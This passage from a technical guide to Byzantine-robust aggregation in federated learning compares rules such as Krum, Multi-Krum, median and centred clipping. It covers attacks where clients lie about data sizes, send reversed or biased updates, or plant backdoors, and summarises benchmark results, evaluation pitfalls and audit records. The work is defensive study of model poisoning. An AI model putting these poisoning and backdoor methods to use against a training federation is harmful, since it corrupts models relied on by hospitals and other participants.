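Shares also change when a client is absent. No hospital in the heart-disease federation holds half the data, but Hungary has 59.9% of what remains if Cleveland misses a round, and Cleveland has 63.4% if Hungary does. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation, leaving out each large client in turn.

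### Declared sizes

Malkani assumed that hospitals report their true number of records, which the server normally cannot verify. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested attackers who lie about this number. In one test, a single client claimed 10 million records, and in another, 10% of clients claimed a million each. Whenever the server used the declared sizes, accuracy fell quickly, whether it aggregated with the average, the median or the trimmed mean.

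They propose capping the sizes that clients declare. If up to f clients might be Byzantine, the server chooses the highest cap at which the f largest clients together hold no more than a set share of the total weight. For a weighted median, that share must be below one half.

In the skin-lesion federation, the five smaller centres hold 8,667 records, so with f = 1 the server must count fewer than 8,667 of centre 0's 9,930 records. With f = 2, it must count fewer than 2,752 records from any centre, which also reduces centre 1's weight. In tests without attackers by Portnoy and colleagues, capped weights gave about the same accuracy as full weights, while ignoring sizes reduced accuracy, especially under the median. A cap prevents f attackers from holding half the total weight, but the breast-cancer results suggest that a client with well below half can still do more damage than it could if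 all clients counted equally.

Flower's Multi-Krum uses the safer order. It first selects updates by distance, then averages them, weighting each by the number of examples its client declares. A selected client that claims 10 million examples would still determine almost the entire average, although the distance test limits how unusual its update can be.

### Separating lost data from attack damage

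When a large hospital attacks, the federation also loses its honest data. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained a third model for each comparison, in which the attacker was simply absent. This leave-out control splits the total change in score into two parts:

attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control).

The first part is the effect of the hospital's absence, and the second is the damage from its attack. All three scores cover the same honest hospitals. The absent hospital still draws its random numbers in each round, so the others train on the same batches of data as when it takes part.

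The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when Cleveland attacks the heart-disease federation.

| Rule | Cleveland's absence | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −15.4 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −18.8 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −20.2 |
| Weighted average | −1.9 | −15.7 | −17.6 |
| Weighted median | −4.5 | −4.3 | −8.8 |

The control shows that the attack did no measurable damage beyond removing Cleveland's contribution. An operator who saw only the totals would conclude that the median had failed, because it lost more than the plain average.

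Lost data alone cannot explain the rest of the drop, although Malkani says it does. The plain average lost only 8.2 points when the same records were missing, so the other 11 must come from how the median combines the three remaining hospitals' updates. The control therefore shows that the median resisted the attack, but not that it was a good choice for this federation.

The weighted median did better in total because Hungary's model happened to work well for the remaining hospitals. With Cleveland absent, Hungary held more than half the weight and so determined the model by itself.

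The unweighted robust rules gave almost no benefit on the heart-disease model. Averaged over all attackers and attacks, its accuracy was 64.1% to 65.0% with these rules and 64.3% with plain averaging. The weighted median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 4.6 to 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for weighted averaging. Malkani recommends keeping weights out of the filtering step. The skin-lesion and breast-cancer results support that advice, but the heart-disease results favour weighting. The advice is still sensible for an operator who mainly wants to limit the worst case.

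Small federations can also invalidate the attack tests. One standard attack hides its updates within the normal spread of the honest ones, at a distance from the average that depends on n and f. With four or six clients and f = 1, its formula gives a distance of zero, so the attacker sends the average and does no harm. Malkani therefore added a version with a distance of one standard deviation. Under that version, the worst-served honest hospital in the heart-disease federation lost 9.5 points with the median and almost nothing with plain averaging.

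### Who pays when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to any mismatch between f and the true number of Byzantine clients, b. If f is lower than b, the error can be unlimited. If f is at least b, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below

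f/(n − b − f).

With no attackers and f = 1, this minimum is 0.01 for 100 clients but 0.2 for six and 0.33 for four. With six clients, raising f to 2 increases it to 0.5. Each attacker a federation prepares for therefore raises the minimum much more when the federation is small.

Malkani measured the cost with no attackers, f = 1 and no sample-size weighting.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
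|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | invalid | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Krum lost 13 points on the breast-cancer data because it selected Canada, the smallest region, with 40 training patients, in nearly three-quarters of rounds. That is 4.4 times as often as if it had selected every region equally.

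Centred clipping lost almost nothing without an attack, and Malkani considers it the best overall compromise. However, it lost 8.7 points when the Northeast attacked the breast-cancer federation, the most of any unweighted robust rule. The trimmed mean lost 1.5 points without an attack and 4.7 to the attack, so it looks preferable where an attack by a large client is a serious concern.

The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to clients whose updates were farthest from the combined result. In the heart-disease federation, that client was the smallest hospital, Switzerland, which had between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. In the skin-lesion federation, it was the largest centre, centre 0, whose influence fell to 48% of an equal share under the median and 43% under the geometric median. The smallest centre gained influence, and accuracy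 for its patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median. An operator therefore cannot predict from size alone which clients will lose influence.

Weighting shifts the loss of accuracy towards small hospitals. In the heart-disease federation, weighted averaging raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered it for the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. Under the weighted median, the Swiss hospital had no influence.

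Other researchers report the same problem for clients that the model serves badly. *FUSE* (2026) examined the 20% of honest updates from the clients with the highest error. Screening updates by their length rejected 22% to 36% of these updates, and up to 92% under the worst attack. The paper's own method rejected at most 10% of them while removing at least 86% of Byzantine updates, so better screening can reduce these rejections. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* warns more generally that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives.

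### How far these results apply

Malkani's models are simple: logistic regression for heart disease, a linear survival model for breast cancer, and a single trainable layer on top of a fixed image network for skin lesions. Large networks might respond differently to the same rules. The breast-cancer test data contain only 32 deaths, including two in Europe and one in Canada, so the regional results are unreliable. Three federations are also too few to establish which hospitals usually lose influence. The limits on client count and data share, however, follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any model.

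Mitra and colleagues' study of aircraft engines allows a comparison because it includes the four-client Krum runs that Malkani excluded as invalid. The table gives the typical error, in flight cycles, in predicting an engine's remaining life. Both attackers reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten.

| Rule | 4 clients, no attack | 4 clients, 2 attackers | 6 clients, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
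| Average | 16.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 16.7 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Median | 16.7 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

With four clients, the median and trimmed mean were again the same rule. With six, they differed only because Mitra and colleagues trimmed 25% of the values from each end, which rounds down to one value out of six and leaves one of the two attackers in the average. Trimming two from each end would have made the trimmed mean identical to the median.

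Krum's success with four clients depended on the attack. Each attacker multiplied its own update, so the two hostile updates were ten times as far apart as the originals. Had they been identical, each would have had a close neighbour. Even against the attacks tested, Krum was erratic. In one of five repetitions, its error was about 41 cycles instead of about 19, because it selected an honest client whose model fitted poorly.

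Without attackers, Krum reduced performance much less here than on the breast-cancer data. One likely reason is that each of the four clients held data on 50 engines, so Krum could not select a client with far less data than the rest. Tests with equal-sized clients can therefore underestimate how much Krum would reduce performance in a real federation.

### The check

1. Take the smallest number of updates expected in any round as n, and the largest number of Byzantine clients expected in a round as f. If n ≤ 2f, no rule is valid.
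2. Require n ≥ 2f + 3 for Krum and Multi-Krum, and n ≥ 4f + 3 for Bulyan. Do this by hand, whatever the software accepts.
3. If n − 2f is 1 or 2, treat the trimmed mean and the median as the same rule.
4. Find out where the rule uses sample-size weights. If it uses them inside a median, geometric median or centred clipping, add up the f largest shares, and repeat the sum with each large client absent. If any total reaches half, drop the weights or apply them only after selecting updates by count.
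5. If clients declare their own sizes, verify or cap them before using them as weights.
6. In a trial without attackers, compare each client's accuracy with its accuracy under plain averaging. In trials with an attacker, add a run in which that client is absent.

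## Testing the rule against attacks before use

A rule can pass every check on client numbers and weights and still fail under attack, so an operator can train a trial model with simulated Byzantine clients before the real training starts. The trial cannot prove that a rule is safe, so it is mainly useful for rejecting bad ones.

### Four kinds of attack

Different attacks expose different weaknesses, so the trial needs at least one of each kind.

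- Crude attacks, such as random noise or reversed updates, expose rules that put no limit on how far one client can move the result.
- Small coordinated biases, in which several clients shift their updates the same way by less than the normal spread of honest updates, expose rules that look only for outliers.
- Fitted attacks, in which the attacker knows the rule and looks for harmful updates that will pass it, expose rules that work only while they stay secret.
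- Backdoors expose rules that keep the combined update close to the honest average but let through a small, harmful departure from it.

### A plan for the trial

The trial should copy the planned federation as closely as possible, with the same model, number of clients per round and amount of local training. Ideally, it should use real records, divided as the clients hold them. If the operator has to simulate the division, a common method is to draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into shares. The parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. At α = 0.1, some clients hold only a few classes, while at α = 0.5 the classes are spread more evenly.

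1. Train with plain averaging and with each candidate rule while nobody attacks. Tune each rule's settings at this stage and then fix them, because a real operator cannot tune them to an unknown attack.
2. Add f Byzantine clients and run every kind of attack. Keep plain averaging in the comparison, since an attack that does it no harm may be too weak to test the other rules.
3. Repeat with fewer and with more than f attackers. In a small federation, let each client take a turn as the attacker, and add runs in which that client is absent.
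4. For each backdoor, measure how often the chosen inputs produce the attacker's answer, and compare this with a model that nobody attacked.
5. Record final accuracy for each client and each class, and judge each rule by its worst result as well as its average.
6. Repeat all runs with at least five random seeds and report the spread.

### Results from the FLPoison benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a public test suite called FLPoison for *SoK* (2025, not the 2024 survey of verification methods with the same short title). They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the data split evenly and unevenly (α = 0.5). They also used two training methods, one in which clients send an update after a single local step and one in which they send it after several. This gives 2,040 combinations.

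The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over both training methods and the eight attacks in which clients manipulate their updates directly.

| Rule | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| Krum | 71 | 46 | 70 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 68 | 47 | 70 | 59 |
| Bulyan | 68 | 45 | 69 | 57 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 44 | 63 | 60 |
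| Coordinate-wise median | 89 | 56 | 72 | 66 |
| Centred clipping | 79 | 55 | 65 | 59 |
| FLTrust | 94 | 90 | 74 | 70 |

On evenly split CIFAR-10 data, every robust rule beat plain averaging. On unevenly split MNIST data, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all did worse than plain averaging, and the median and centred clipping did only slightly better. FLTrust did best throughout, but its server had reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage few operators have.

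Among the other rules in the table, the median came first in every column, although the proven distance guarantees are better for the trimmed mean. The trimming setting may explain this, since hostile values stay in the average if the server trims fewer values than there are attackers.

In FLPoison, bucketing followed by Krum had the lowest average of any defence that ran on both datasets, at 39% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. But Karimireddy and colleagues found that bucketing helped both with and without attackers. The results may differ because bucketing left Krum too few clean buckets in FLPoison.

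Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers among 50 clients on MNIST. Raising it from 5 to 24 lowered accuracy by about 35% under Krum and about 1% under FLTrust. We can learn little about Krum's guarantee from its result with 24 attackers, because Krum needs 51 clients to tolerate that many.

### Results against backdoors

The ranking changes for attacks on the clients' training data. FLPoison includes six backdoor attacks and one in which clients falsify labels to cause a chosen error. The next table shows the percentage of targeted inputs on which the model gave the attacker's answer, so lower is better.

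| Rule | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84 | 69 | 57 | 59 |
| Krum | 16 | 42 | 8 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum | 15 | 50 | 9 | 9 |
| Bulyan | 15 | 40 | 9 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 79 | 60 | 67 | 57 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 40 | 45 | 52 | 57 |
| Centred clipping | 84 | 64 | 64 | 55 |
| FLTrust | 21 | 17 | 47 | 46 |

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which can reject a whole update, protected best against backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, while the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave almost no protection. This is probably because a backdoor update is unusual as a whole but most of its individual values are ordinary, so trimming each parameter separately leaves much of the backdoor in place, and clipping shortens the update without changing its direction. On uneven MNIST data, the attacks succeeded at least 40% of the time even against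 Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan.

Krum protected the model, but on uneven CIFAR-10 data its models classified only 50% of ordinary images correctly under these attacks, compared with 62% for Multi-Krum and 72% for the median. Multi-Krum is therefore a better choice than Krum against backdoors, while the median is preferable if the operator is mainly concerned about general damage.

Averaging success rates across attacks understates the threat from the strongest backdoors. Across all the defences on CIFAR-10, a simple attack called BadNets succeeded 74% of the time, while a more elaborate one that needs careful tuning succeeded 5% of the time.

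### Six ways a test can flatter a defence

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found six common weaknesses in the tests. To measure the effects of these weaknesses, they re-tested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20% of the clients malicious. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past rounds and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by estimating the updates that clients would have sent in a clean training run.

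About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, whose digits are so easy to learn that a model can stay accurate even with a poor defence. An attack on the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. In another test, with slightly altered data, FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST but missed every attacker on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting divided by writer.

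In around half the papers, every client had a similar mix of data, which keeps honest updates close together and makes hostile ones easy to spot. The way researchers create uneven data also matters. One popular method sorts clients into groups, each with more data from one class, so each client's data closely resembles that of others in its group. When Khan and colleagues made such a split more uneven on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 84% to 75%. When they did the same with Dirichlet splits, which resemble real federations more closely, it fell from 80% to 59%. Without an attack, accuracy fell by only five points and two points respectively, so a test without attackers would not have shown most of the difference.

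About 40% of the papers used a slow training method in which clients send one gradient per round. This gives attackers more time to do damage, so a defence has more to repair. In FedRecover's original evaluation, an attack over 2,000 rounds reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. FedRecover then restored the lost two points.

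Only 24% of the papers tested a cross-device federation. A small test misses resource demands that grow with scale, such as the roughly 200 gigabytes that Khan and colleagues needed to store past updates for FedRecover in one MNIST run. It also misses the problem that FedRecover and FLDetector both need a history for each client, which phones rarely have. Retraining without the attackers was sometimes better than using FedRecover. For the same number of rounds of client work, retraining reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover.

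About 40% of the papers relied on simple attacks. Stronger attacks can change how well a defence appears to work. On the most uneven Fashion-MNIST split, the trimmed mean kept 59% accuracy against an attack with a fixed direction but 51% against one that adapted to the data in each round. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLDetector. On MNIST with federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker. With the slower training method, it missed at least 80% of them and wrongly removed 39% to 48% of the honest clients.

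Crude attacks are useful for eliminating fragile rules, but passing them is not enough. The FLPoison results seem to contradict this advice, because crude attacks were among the most damaging. Across all defences on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 71% without an attack, 50% under random noise and 54% under reversed updates. A small coordinated bias left it at 70%, although the same attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 58%. However, the averages include several defences that cannot handle large disturbances at all, while Krum and the median were designed to handle them.

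Finally, only 4% of the papers reported results for individual clients. On FEMNIST, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients fell below 66%. Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and repeated an attack. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, compared with 43% on balanced data. The model looked more robust because it still did fairly well on the one common class, but its average accuracy per class was only 27%.

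### When a large federation can use the plain average

The same review contains the best evidence for keeping the plain average in a cross-device federation. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with each user as a client. The server sampled 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. An untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of the users were malicious, but it had no effect on plain averaging when the share was small. Khan and colleagues give the threshold as 5% in one passage and 2% in another, or about 17,000 and 6,800 users. Controlling even 6,800 real people's devices would be expensive.

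This result shows only that one attack was harmless on one dataset, not that plain averaging is safe without a limit on update size. Khan and colleagues note that Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage to plain averaging on three other datasets with only 0.01% of clients malicious. One client can also provably control an average. With 2% of users malicious, a sample of 50 contains one attacker on average, and that attacker could send an enormous update.

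Shortening any update longer than C to length C before averaging limits each update's influence and takes little compute. Replacing one honest update with a hostile one can then move the average by at most 2C/n, where n is the number of updates. In a round of 6,500 phones with 65 attackers, the attackers can shift the average by at most 2% of C. In a round of ten hospitals, a single attacker can shift it by up to 20% of C, so the reassuring result for phones does not apply to hospitals.

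In FLPoison, this kind of clipping raised average accuracy when attackers manipulated updates directly, from 62% to 78% on MNIST and from 57% to 65% on CIFAR-10. It barely affected backdoors, which succeeded 76% of the time on MNIST, compared with 77% under plain averaging.

For a large federation of phones, a limit on the length of each client's update is usually the better starting point. Unlike Krum or Multi-Krum, it works with secure aggregation and keeps a contribution from every user. It may be worth giving up those advantages if a backdoor could cause serious harm, or if anyone can enrol clients. In an open system, an attacker could imitate thousands of phones in software instead of taking them over.

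### Two recent defences

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, tried to make Krum work better on uneven data by comparing updates in fewer dimensions.

1. The server keeps the combined updates from the last 50 rounds, drops those with extreme lengths and finds the main directions in which the rest vary.
2. It measures each client's new update along those directions and uses Krum's scores to select several updates.
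3. It removes selected updates that depart too far from those directions and averages the rest.

The published settings conflict. Dropping a tenth of the stored updates at each end leaves 40, too few to define the 50 directions the settings require. According to the text, the server should then use the coordinate-wise median. The reported results differ from the median's, so the code probably handles the problem differently, but someone who followed the text exactly could run the median in every round.

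Tripathi and colleagues tested Krum, Multi-Krum and SpectralKrum on CIFAR-10, with the data split very unevenly across clients (α = 0.1). The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and two of the ten were Byzantine. Krum's accuracy was between 26% and 28% under every attack and 26.8% without one, so the attacks did not cause its low accuracy. When each client holds only a few classes, following one client's update per round pulls the model towards different classes in turn. SpectralKrum averaged 46%, well above Krum but below Multi-Krum's 50%, and took 1,312 milliseconds per round, compared with 8 for Multi-Krum. These results give an operator little reason to choose the more complicated SpectralKrum over Multi-Krum.

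In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) have the server learn how much weight to give each client, using two exchanges per round.

1. Each client sends a gradient gᵢ, and the server combines the gradients with the current weights to make a trial model.
2. Each client returns its error eᵢ on the trial model and a new gradient.
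3. The server calculates a score for each client:

hᵢ = wᵢ + αβ · ⟨gᵢ, ḡ⟩ − β · eᵢ

4. It keeps the s highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1, with a cap on each. All other clients get zero weight.
5. It updates the model with the original gradients and the new weights.

Here wᵢ is the client's current weight, ḡ is the weighted average of the new gradients, and α and β are step sizes (this α is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter). A client gains weight if its gradient aligns with the group's direction and loses weight if its error is high. If s is n − f and the cap is 1/(n − f), the server takes an unweighted average of the gradients from n − f selected clients.

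The score may reduce the influence of an honest client whose difficult data gives it a high error, even though that client most needs the model to improve. Clients also report their own errors, so an attacker can lie about them. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate bound for that case. Their main guarantee assumes that no hostile gradient is longer than the longest honest one, and they suggest clipping gradients to enforce this.

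In tests with 200 clients, learned weights usually gave the highest accuracy. With moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data and 40% of clients falsifying labels, they reached 70.5%, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best. They were weaker against a small coordinated bias, an attack designed to get past robust rules. With 40% attackers and very uneven data, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28%, compared with 34% for centred clipping. On MNIST under the same conditions, plain averaging reached 84%, ahead of learned weights at 70% and far ahead of Krum at 12%.

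### Why the rankings disagree

The next table compares percent accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data. The FLPoison column again averages results over eight attacks, and the SpectralKrum column averages results over six attacks and a run with no attack. The last two columns come from Parsa and colleagues' tests with moderately uneven data and 20% of clients malicious.

| Rule | FLPoison | SpectralKrum tests | Learned-weights tests, false labels | Learned-weights tests, small bias |
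|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 51 | 26 | 25 | 45 |
| Multi-Krum | 59 | 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Bulyan | 57 | 39 | 71 | 50 |
| Trimmed mean | 60 | 52 | 72 | 69 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66 | 45 | 71 | 59 |
| Geometric median | 67 | 53 | 70 | 65 |
| Centred clipping | 59 | not tested | 66 | 73 |
| Learned weights | not tested | not tested | 73 | 72 |

Every column shows that Krum is a poor choice for uneven data. The other rules rank differently from column to column, and much of the difference comes from the test conditions.

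The amount of local training can decide whether a rule beats the average. On uneven CIFAR-10 data in FLPoison, when clients sent an update after one step, Multi-Krum's accuracy was 46% and the plain average's was 51%. When clients trained for longer, Multi-Krum reached 72% and the average 57%. An operator who tests Multi-Krum with a different training method from the one used in deployment could therefore reject it when it would work well, or adopt it when it would do harm.

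Some results come from invalid or unusual settings. Bulyan needs 11 clients to tolerate two attackers, but the SpectralKrum tests had only ten per round. Parsa and colleagues stopped the geometric median after three steps. This may help explain why its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, under one attack with very uneven data and 20% attackers. They also acknowledge running Bulyan with more attackers than its guarantee allows. With 40% attackers, changing the number of updates Bulyan selected raised its accuracy on MNIST from 73% to as high as 88%. In another such test, its accuracy over five runs averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 34 points, so an operator would have learned almost nothing from a single run. Errors in evaluation code can also change how rules rank.

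The tests also divide the data differently. Parsa and colleagues split their 200 clients into ten groups, a method that Khan and colleagues criticise, so each client had 19 others with nearly the same mix of classes. The Dirichlet split in the SpectralKrum tests doesn't guarantee that any client has such close matches, which makes it harder to distinguish unusual honest clients from attackers.

Even within one set of results, the best rule can depend on whether an operator compares average or worst-case accuracy. In Tripathi and colleagues' SpectralKrum tests, the geometric median had a higher average accuracy than Multi-Krum (53% against 50%). But its worst result was 40%, under an attack designed to get past defences that look for unusual directions, while Multi-Krum never fell below 47%. On these figures, Multi-Krum is the better choice for an operator who expects a capable attacker. The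 tests also averaged accuracy over all rounds, which lowers every score and favours rules that let the model learn quickly. They did not include plain averaging, so the results don't measure how much any rule improved on having no defence.

Both papers report only ordinary accuracy for their backdoor tests. In Parsa and colleagues' test on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data with 40% of clients malicious, plain averaging kept 69.7% accuracy and learned weights kept 70.1%. A reader cannot tell from these figures whether either model contained the backdoor. In FLPoison, attacks on the training data succeeded against plain averaging more than half the time on CIFAR-10.

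## What a record of the rule must contain

Test results apply only to the exact rule that the operator tested. A rule record is the stored statement of which aggregation rule the server used, with which settings and code, in which rounds. A name such as "Multi-Krum" is too vague because it covers calculations that return very different results from the same updates.

### One name, several rules

In the table, every rule takes as input the seven updates from the running example. Five honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8, which average 1.18, and two Byzantine clients each send 10.

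| Name | Details that the name leaves open | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | f = 2, three neighbours | 1.0 |
| Krum | f = 2, four neighbours | 1.2 |
| Krum | f = 0, five neighbours | 1.8 |
| Multi-Krum | f = 2, m = 5 | 1.18 |
| Multi-Krum | f = 1, m = 6 | 2.65 |
| Multi-Krum | f = 2, m = 5, every update first clipped to 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Multi-Krum | f = 2, m = 5, weighted by declared record counts | 1.58 |

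With f = 2, the original Krum score covers three neighbours, while the later version, which Allouah and colleagues describe as an adaptation, covers four. The fourth neighbour of each of the four lowest updates is 1.8, and the later version selects 1.2 because it is the closest of the four to 1.8.

Multi-Krum returns 1.18 with f = 2 and 2.65 with f = 1, although m equals n − f in both cases. A record that gave only the formula for m would not show which value of f was used.

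Clipping, which operators use to limit attackers, helps the attackers in this example. Shortening every update to at most 1.5 reduces both attackers' updates and the honest 1.8 to 1.5. Because these three updates are now identical, Multi-Krum averages them with 1.0 and 1.1 and drops the honest 0.8 and 1.2.

The result of 1.58 assumes that the client that sent 1.8 declares ten times as many records as each of the others. Flower's Multi-Krum weights the selected updates by declared record count. Velocity, a small federated-learning library, weights them equally because Byzantine clients can lie about their record counts.

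Software defaults also differ, so the same settings can give different results. Suppose an operator sets f = 2 and leaves m at its default. In Flower and Blades, that default is 1, so "Multi-Krum" is Krum and returns 1.0. The default of n − f − 2 in *Krum / Multi-Krum* gives 1.1, and Velocity's default of n − f gives 1.18. If the operator also leaves f at its default in Flower, the result is 1.8.

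Descriptions of Bulyan's second stage also differ. The original version averages the values closest to the median, while Velocity's documentation describes a trimmed mean. If seven updates survive the first stage with values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 5, 6 and 7, the three closest to the median average 1.2, but trimming two from each end leaves 1.2, 1.3 and 5, which average 2.5.

Even a single experiment can use several settings of a rule under one name. *FedLNS* (2026), a study of federated language models, sets Multi-Krum's f and m according to the share of malicious clients, which ranges from 0 to 40% of 200 clients. A real operator would not know that share. The server selected 20 clients per round, for which Krum's original condition limits f to at most 8. With 80 malicious clients and random selection, about 40% of rounds would include more than eight malicious clients, so no valid f would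 cover those rounds.

### What else can change the output

Many programs switch to another rule when something goes wrong. In *FedReason* (2026), a language model writes the aggregation program and revises it during training. Every program it wrote fell back to plain averaging if an error occurred. One program had a bug that triggered this fallback for the model's final layer every time, but the server recorded no failure. The error message appeared only in the program's printed output. The language model found it there and corrected the program at round 21. On the seven numbers, such a fallback would return 3.7 under the name of a robust rule. A record must therefore include the fallback conditions and a list of the rounds in which they applied.

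Some rules also carry information from one round to the next. The programs in *FedReason* kept a suspicion count for each client, so the same updates could produce different results depending on earlier rounds. Centred clipping depends on a reference point, typically the previous round's output. To repeat one round, an auditor needs these stored values as well as the updates.

Which numbers a rule compares can matter as much as how it compares them. Many image networks store running averages of their internal signals, called normalisation statistics, alongside the parameters they learn. A 2026 study of backdoors that several clients plant together, also titled *SoK*, had to correct how its defences handled these statistics. In the original runs, all 20 CIFAR-10 tests of a defence called FLAME stopped after six to eight rounds because the model no longer produced finite numbers. The corrected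 code leaves the statistics out of every defence calculation and averages them separately over the accepted clients. Both versions of the defence are called FLAME, so the name alone doesn't show how the statistics were handled.

A code version helps an auditor find errors that can't be seen from the rule's name and settings. Suppose a test program calculates a client's weight from its clean model, then corrupts the update and applies the old weight to it. The recorded name and settings would be correct, but the weight would have been calculated without using the corrupted update. An auditor could find this error only by reading the code or running it again.

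The number format can also determine which client the rule selects. Flower Labs calculates the squared distance between two models x and y as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩, which subtracts large numbers to get a small one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart. If the squared lengths are that large, the program cannot reliably rank distances that differ by less than 0.001, and two computers may select different clients.

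Some rules make random choices, such as bucketing followed by a median, which can return 3.6 or about 1.48 from the seven updates depending on where the shuffle places the attackers. A random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, lets an auditor repeat the shuffle. The operator has to fix the seed before the updates arrive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise try different seeds until one gave the desired result.

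### Three audit questions

An audit can check whether the operator declared a rule, whether the server followed it, and whether the rule was a sensible choice. The answers are independent. If the operator declares Krum with f = 0 and the server runs it exactly, the server has followed the declared rule, but the rule was a poor choice. If the server secretly switches to Multi-Krum with f = 2, it gets a better result on the seven numbers but violates the declaration.

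*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026) reviews this kind of evidence for accountability. It says that after an attack, investigators need evidence of who acted, what changed and when, and a way to verify that evidence independently. It also warns that a dishonest server can "fork" the model by giving different clients different versions. A record should therefore identify its author and date, and contain a hash of each round's resulting model. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so clients can compare the recorded hash with the hash of the model they received.

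Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that a corrupt server might alter similarity scores, thresholds or selection decisions during a round, as well as drop or reweight updates. The record therefore needs entries for every round, because a single statement at the start of training cannot reveal such tampering. In the *FedReason* runs with attackers, the programs excluded clients in 225 of 240 rounds, so the list of exclusions describes a large part of what the rule did.

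The table matches each field with what it lets an auditor check and the questions it helps to answer.

| Field | What an auditor can check | Declared? | Followed? | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, date and signature | who chose the rule, and whether they did so before training | yes | | |
| Rule and exact definition | which formula to repeat, including how it breaks ties | yes | yes | yes |
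| f, m, clipping radius or stopping point | whether the settings suit the number of clients | yes | yes | yes |
| Weighting | whether one client could control the result, and who verified its size | yes | yes | yes |
| Steps before aggregation, in order | which numbers the rule received | yes | yes | yes |
| Values carried between rounds | where the calculation started | | yes | |
| Fallback conditions and each use | when another rule replaced the declared one | yes | yes | yes |
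| Code version and number format | whether the program matches the definition | yes | yes | |
| Random seed | whether a repeat gives the same choices | yes | yes | |
| Rounds covered | whether any round lacks a declared rule | yes | yes | |
| Clients admitted, excluded and weighted in each round | who influenced the model and who lost influence | | yes | yes |
| Hashes of updates and resulting models | whether the inputs and output are the original ones | | yes | |
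| Reason for the choice, with test results | whether the evidence supports the rule and its settings | | | yes |

The field for f, m and similar settings should also give the minimum number of clients that the rule's guarantee requires, because a program can run with fewer. Krum, for example, can run with as few as f + 3 clients. Mitra and colleagues describe all their four-client Krum results as empirical, so readers know not to cite the theorem in support of those results.

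The stated reason for the choice should cover the options the operator rejected. In the study of coordinated backdoors, the researchers had to choose a noise level for one defence. Three candidates reduced accuracy by 2.1, 4.7 and 16.1 points when nobody attacked, so the researchers tried smaller values and chose one that reduced it by 0.8 points. They made that choice before running any attacks. A record of this lets an auditor see that the researchers did not pick the setting because it beat a particular attack.

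### A filled-in record

This invented record covers the seven-client example, with clients A to G sending 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.8, 10 and 10 in round 12.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author and date | Technical lead of the federation, signed the day before round 1 |
| Rule and definition | One-pass Multi-Krum with the 2017 score: the sum of squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. Ties go to the earlier letter. |
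| Settings | f = 2, m = 5, at least seven updates per round |
| Weighting | Equal |
| Steps before aggregation | None |
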